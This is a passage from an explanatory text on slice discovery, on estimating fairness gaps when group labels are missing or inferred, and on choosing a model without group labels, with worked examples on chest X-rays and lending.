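Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had a known group on which the model did badly because the group was rare, lacked a feature that usually went with the label, or had many wrong labels. Domino found the known group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of group. A developer who finds no such group with Domino therefore has little reason to conclude that none exists.

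When the weakness came from a correlation, the much simpler method of sorting cases by true label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering. This makes sense for the collapsed lungs, since the missed cases would already be mostly patients without drains.

The choice of numbers in the first step also mattered. In photographs, using the classifier's own internal features instead of CLIP's lowered one measure of how well the method recovered the group by nearly 15 points, though the difference was much smaller for correlations. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason: training encourages a network to discard details irrelevant to its task. If an X-ray machine's settings cause errors but leave little trace in the classifier's features, clustering those features will not reveal the problem.

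Papers on newer methods report better results. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested its own method in 886 public settings and ranked it above Domino for all three types of weakness. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first predicts concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the label from them. It then clusters the model's errors by the concepts that most affect its predictions. The table gives results for Waterbirds and for photographs of cats and dogs in which cats are usually indoors. Each cell gives the percentage of a slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known group, then the same percentage for the whole slice.

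| Method | Waterbirds | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple clustering (k-means) | 9%, 3% | 15%, 16% |
| GEORGE | 18%, 8% | 84%, 72% |
| HiBug2 | 25%, 25% | 50%, 44% |
| Domino | 62%, 24% | 86%, 40% |
| CB-SLICE | 83%, 76% | 91%, 86% |

GEORGE, which clusters a model's internal features within each class, did well on one dataset and badly on the other. The ten most typical images in Domino's slices were much purer than the slices as a whole, so someone who looked only at those ten would overestimate the slices' purity.

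The comparison may make CB-SLICE look better than it is, because CB-SLICE sorts only the errors, while the other methods also have to sort the correct predictions. Errors come disproportionately from the known weak groups, so even a random sample of errors might score well. Konforti and colleagues did not compare CB-SLICE with the simple sorting by label and prediction that had beaten Domino on correlations. CB-SLICE also needs training images labelled with concepts, including 112 concepts for the birds' bodies alone.

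### Slices in real medical data

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Domino that does not need the true labels. They fitted it to one set of images and applied the resulting slices to another. In chest X-rays, it consistently found slices with less than 60% accuracy, while most had about 90%. Grouping patients by recorded information, such as age, sex and other illnesses, did not reveal such low accuracy. The slices did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so slice discovery cannot replace checking demographic groups.

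In photographs of skin lesions, the model was only 5% accurate on one slice. The slice contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so nearly all the errors must have been benign lesions misclassified as malignant. Domino uses the model's predictions to form slices, which tends to group together lesions that the model flags as malignant. Malignant lesions are rare in this dataset, so most flagged lesions will be false alarms even if the model works equally well for every kind of patient. The slice's low accuracy therefore may not mean that the model works worse for a particular group of patients.

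### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A developer can act on a slice only after working out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. The students saw 20 images at a time, taken from a Domino slice, from a slice found by another method called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors. They then described where they thought the model did badly.

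The researchers looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was more than 20 points lower on matching photographs than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
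| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and a company that acted on one could spend money collecting photographs it did not need.

A slice that was easy to describe was no more likely to show a real weakness. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices.

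### Why a slice needs fresh data

A slice can be coherent and full of errors even when the model is no worse on that kind of image. Suppose a model detects 80% of trains, both in snow and in general, and so misses 40 of the trains in 200 photographs of trains in snow. A method that looks for similar images with many errors might return 20 of these photographs, including 15 of the misses. People would probably describe the slice as "trains in snow" and see an accuracy of 25%, although the model would still detect about 80% of the trains in new photographs of trains in snow.

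A slice may also look bad by chance. Singh and colleagues note that most methods for finding weak subgroups give only an estimate of performance, without a confidence interval or a statistical test.

Bissoto and colleagues applied the same slicing rule to new images, which tests whether the rule still picks out cases with many errors, but not whether "trains in snow" is the right description of them. To test the description, the developer should write it down, ask someone who cannot see the model's predictions to pick matching cases from unused data, and measure accuracy on those cases. There must be enough cases to distinguish a real gap from sampling error.

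### Using language models to suggest weaknesses

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to suggest what a classifier may be relying on. For collapsed lungs, it compares the average internal features of X-rays that a network classified correctly with those of X-rays it got wrong. It then finds the 100 sentences in a collection of radiology reports that best match the difference and gives them to GPT-4o. Many of these sentences mentioned chest tubes (drains), and GPT-4o suggested that the network might depend on the tubes.

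LADDER then sorted the X-rays by how closely they matched sentences about chest tubes. The network was right on about 98% of the collapsed lungs with tubes and 31% of those without. This was the flaw that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found by hand in the same collection of X-rays. LADDER did not need a report for each X-ray, because the sentences came from a different hospital's records. But it can suggest only weaknesses related to something in the text, and radiologists do not write down everything that might affect a network.

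The words used to explain a group's errors can also mislead. Konforti and colleagues report that, for a group of women whose sex a classifier had misclassified, one method gave the explanation "native" and Domino's method gave "man". Both methods use a separate model to describe the images, so their words may not reflect what caused the classifier's errors.

*GH-ESD* (2025) combines a language model's suggestions with descriptions of specific image regions, then tests each suggested weakness statistically. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) present a method that selects errors in toxic comment detection for a human annotator, who judges whether they belong to the same slice. For several slices, the method identified members with competitive accuracy using the annotator's answers for only 2–10% of the available examples.

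### When a guess replaces the group label

Sometimes a developer knows which groups matter but not who belongs to them. A lender may want to compare approval rates by race without having asked applicants for theirs. It can infer race from surnames and addresses, but Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why this can misstate the gap in approval rates, and they test their analysis on mortgage applications.

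Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. Group A makes up 80% of the applicants in the first and 20% in the second, and everyone else belongs to group B. The lender approves 50% of applicants from the first neighbourhood and 80% from the second. An analyst who assigns each applicant to the larger group in their neighbourhood will report approval rates of 50% for A and 80% for B, a gap of 30 points.

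Alternatively, the analyst can count each applicant from the first neighbourhood as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B, and do the reverse in the second. This weighting gives rates of 56% and 74%, a gap of 18 points. The table shows three situations that would produce the same data.

| Approval rates in the first neighbourhood | In the second | True rate for A | True rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
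| A 50%, B 50% | A 80%, B 80% | 56% | 74% |
| A 45%, B 70% | A 60%, B 85% | 48% | 82% |
| A 60%, B 10% | A 100%, B 75% | 68% | 62% |

The weighted estimate is correct in the first situation but much too small in the second, where the true gap is 34 points. In the third, the lender approves members of A more often, so both methods get the direction of the gap wrong. Chen, Kallus and colleagues show that the weighted method's error depends on how closely approval is related to true group membership among people with the same inferred probabilities. The same problem affects estimates of a model's accuracy, with correct predictions in place of approvals.

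### Putting limits on the true gap

The analyst can still calculate the range of gaps that fit the data. If a neighbourhood has a fraction q of applicants from A and an approval rate of r, the fraction of its applicants who are both in A and approved must be

at least max(0, q + r − 1) and at most min(q, r).

In the first neighbourhood, this is between 0.3 and 0.5, or 300 to 500 people. In the second, it is between 0 and 0.2, or up to 200 people. The lender therefore approved between 300 and 700 of the 1,000 applicants from A. It approved 1,300 people in all, so the gap could be anything from 70 points in favour of B to 10 points in favour of A.

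Better information about group membership narrows the range. If A made up 95% of one neighbourhood and 5% of the other, and the neighbourhoods' approval rates stayed the same, the gap would be between 20 and 40 points in favour of B. An assumption can also narrow the range. In the original example, if approval rates for A and B differ by the same amount, d points, in both neighbourhoods, the gap is 18 + 0.64d, where d is positive if the lender favours B. If d is between −5 and 5, the gap is between about 15 and 21 points. The analyst could check that assumption with a small sample of applicants who state their own race.

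*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses a related approach called quantification, which estimates a group's share of a set of people without having to classify each person correctly. Suppose a tool identifies 70% of A's members correctly but also assigns 20% of B's members to A. If it assigns 40% of the approved applicants to A, then A's true share of them is (40 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 40%. The analyst can do the same for rejected applicants and then calculate the gap in approval rates between A and B. The result is reliable only if the tool's error rates are the same for approved and rejected people, and checking that again requires some true labels.

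*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies inferred groups to medical images. Its method, CAPRA, predicts attributes such as age band and image quality from each image, then corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with recorded attributes. The paper tests CAPRA with five training methods on three datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, but mean accuracy over labels fell in four. In the exception, last-layer retraining on the CheXpert X-rays, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and mean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 81.0%.

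### Choosing a model without group labels

A developer usually saves several versions of a model during training and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Without group labels, the developer cannot tell which version has the highest worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested other ways of choosing in SubpopBench, their comparison of training methods. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy each way of choosing loses compared with the ideal choice, averaged over six datasets.

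| Measure used to choose the version | Loss in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 points |
| Mean accuracy over classes | 2.7 points |
| AUC | 8.4 points |
| Average accuracy | 15.0 points |

A class here means all cases with the same label, such as all blond people in CelebA. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost only 0.4 points on CheXpert, while choosing by average accuracy lost 30.9. On the photographs of cats and dogs, the two measures did about equally well, with losses of 1.5 and 1.9 points.

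Worst-class accuracy works well when a rare label causes the weakness, or when the weak group makes up much of its class. On CelebA it lost 5.0 points, the largest loss of the six. Blond men are about 6% of the blond people in the training data, so raising accuracy on them from 50% to 90% would raise accuracy on the whole class by only about 2.4 points. Random variation among the blond women could easily hide that improvement.

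Class cannot stand in for a group that is equally rare in every class. Suppose the rare group in the example of Model A and Model B is speakers of a particular language, who make up 5% of the cases with each label, and that each model's accuracy on a group is the same for every label. Model A's accuracy is then 94.2% on every class and Model B's is 91.65%. Model A would have both the higher worst-class accuracy and the higher average accuracy, even though it is right on only 60% of the rare group.

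Group labels remain useful even if the developer has them for only a small part of the data. ProME, Wang and colleagues' method, still relies on them for its validation data.

### Should developers collect group data?

The main argument for collecting group data is that nobody can reliably measure a gap between groups without it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that developers can check the relevant subsets of patients and equipment only if the test data include the information needed to identify them. When group membership is inferred instead, the range of possible gaps is wide, and slice discovery may not find the groups that anti-discrimination law protects.

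Ignoring group membership does not guarantee fair treatment either. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that it can leave both groups and a lender worse off. Suppose people with a long credit history have an 85% chance of repaying in one group and 35% in the other, while for people with a short history the figures are reversed. If the groups are the same size, a lender that ignores group membership estimates a 60% chance for everyone and, like the lender in the multicalibration example, may refuse even those with an 85% chance. Using group membership to make lending decisions could break discrimination law, but an audit needs it only to compare results afterwards.

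Collecting data on ethnicity or other group membership can harm the people it describes. Someone could leak the data or use it to discriminate, and members of a very small group may be identifiable even without their names. People who fear this may refuse to answer, and if the model works less well for them than for those who do answer, the measured gap between groups will be too small. Inferring a person's ethnicity instead of asking does not remove the privacy problem, since the developer still holds a sensitive and possibly wrong record about someone who never agreed to it.

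Some laws restrict the use of sensitive data but make room for it when the aim is to detect bias. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data that reveal traits such as a person's ethnic origin, health or religion, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. The AI Act, as published in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. In the United States, lending rules generally bar lenders from asking about race but require mortgage lenders to collect this information so that regulators can look for discrimination.

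A developer can reduce the risk by asking a sample of volunteers which group they belong to, storing the answers separately from the model's other data, and publishing only totals for groups large enough to protect individuals. The published figures would omit the smallest groups, but the developer could still check the model's results for them privately.
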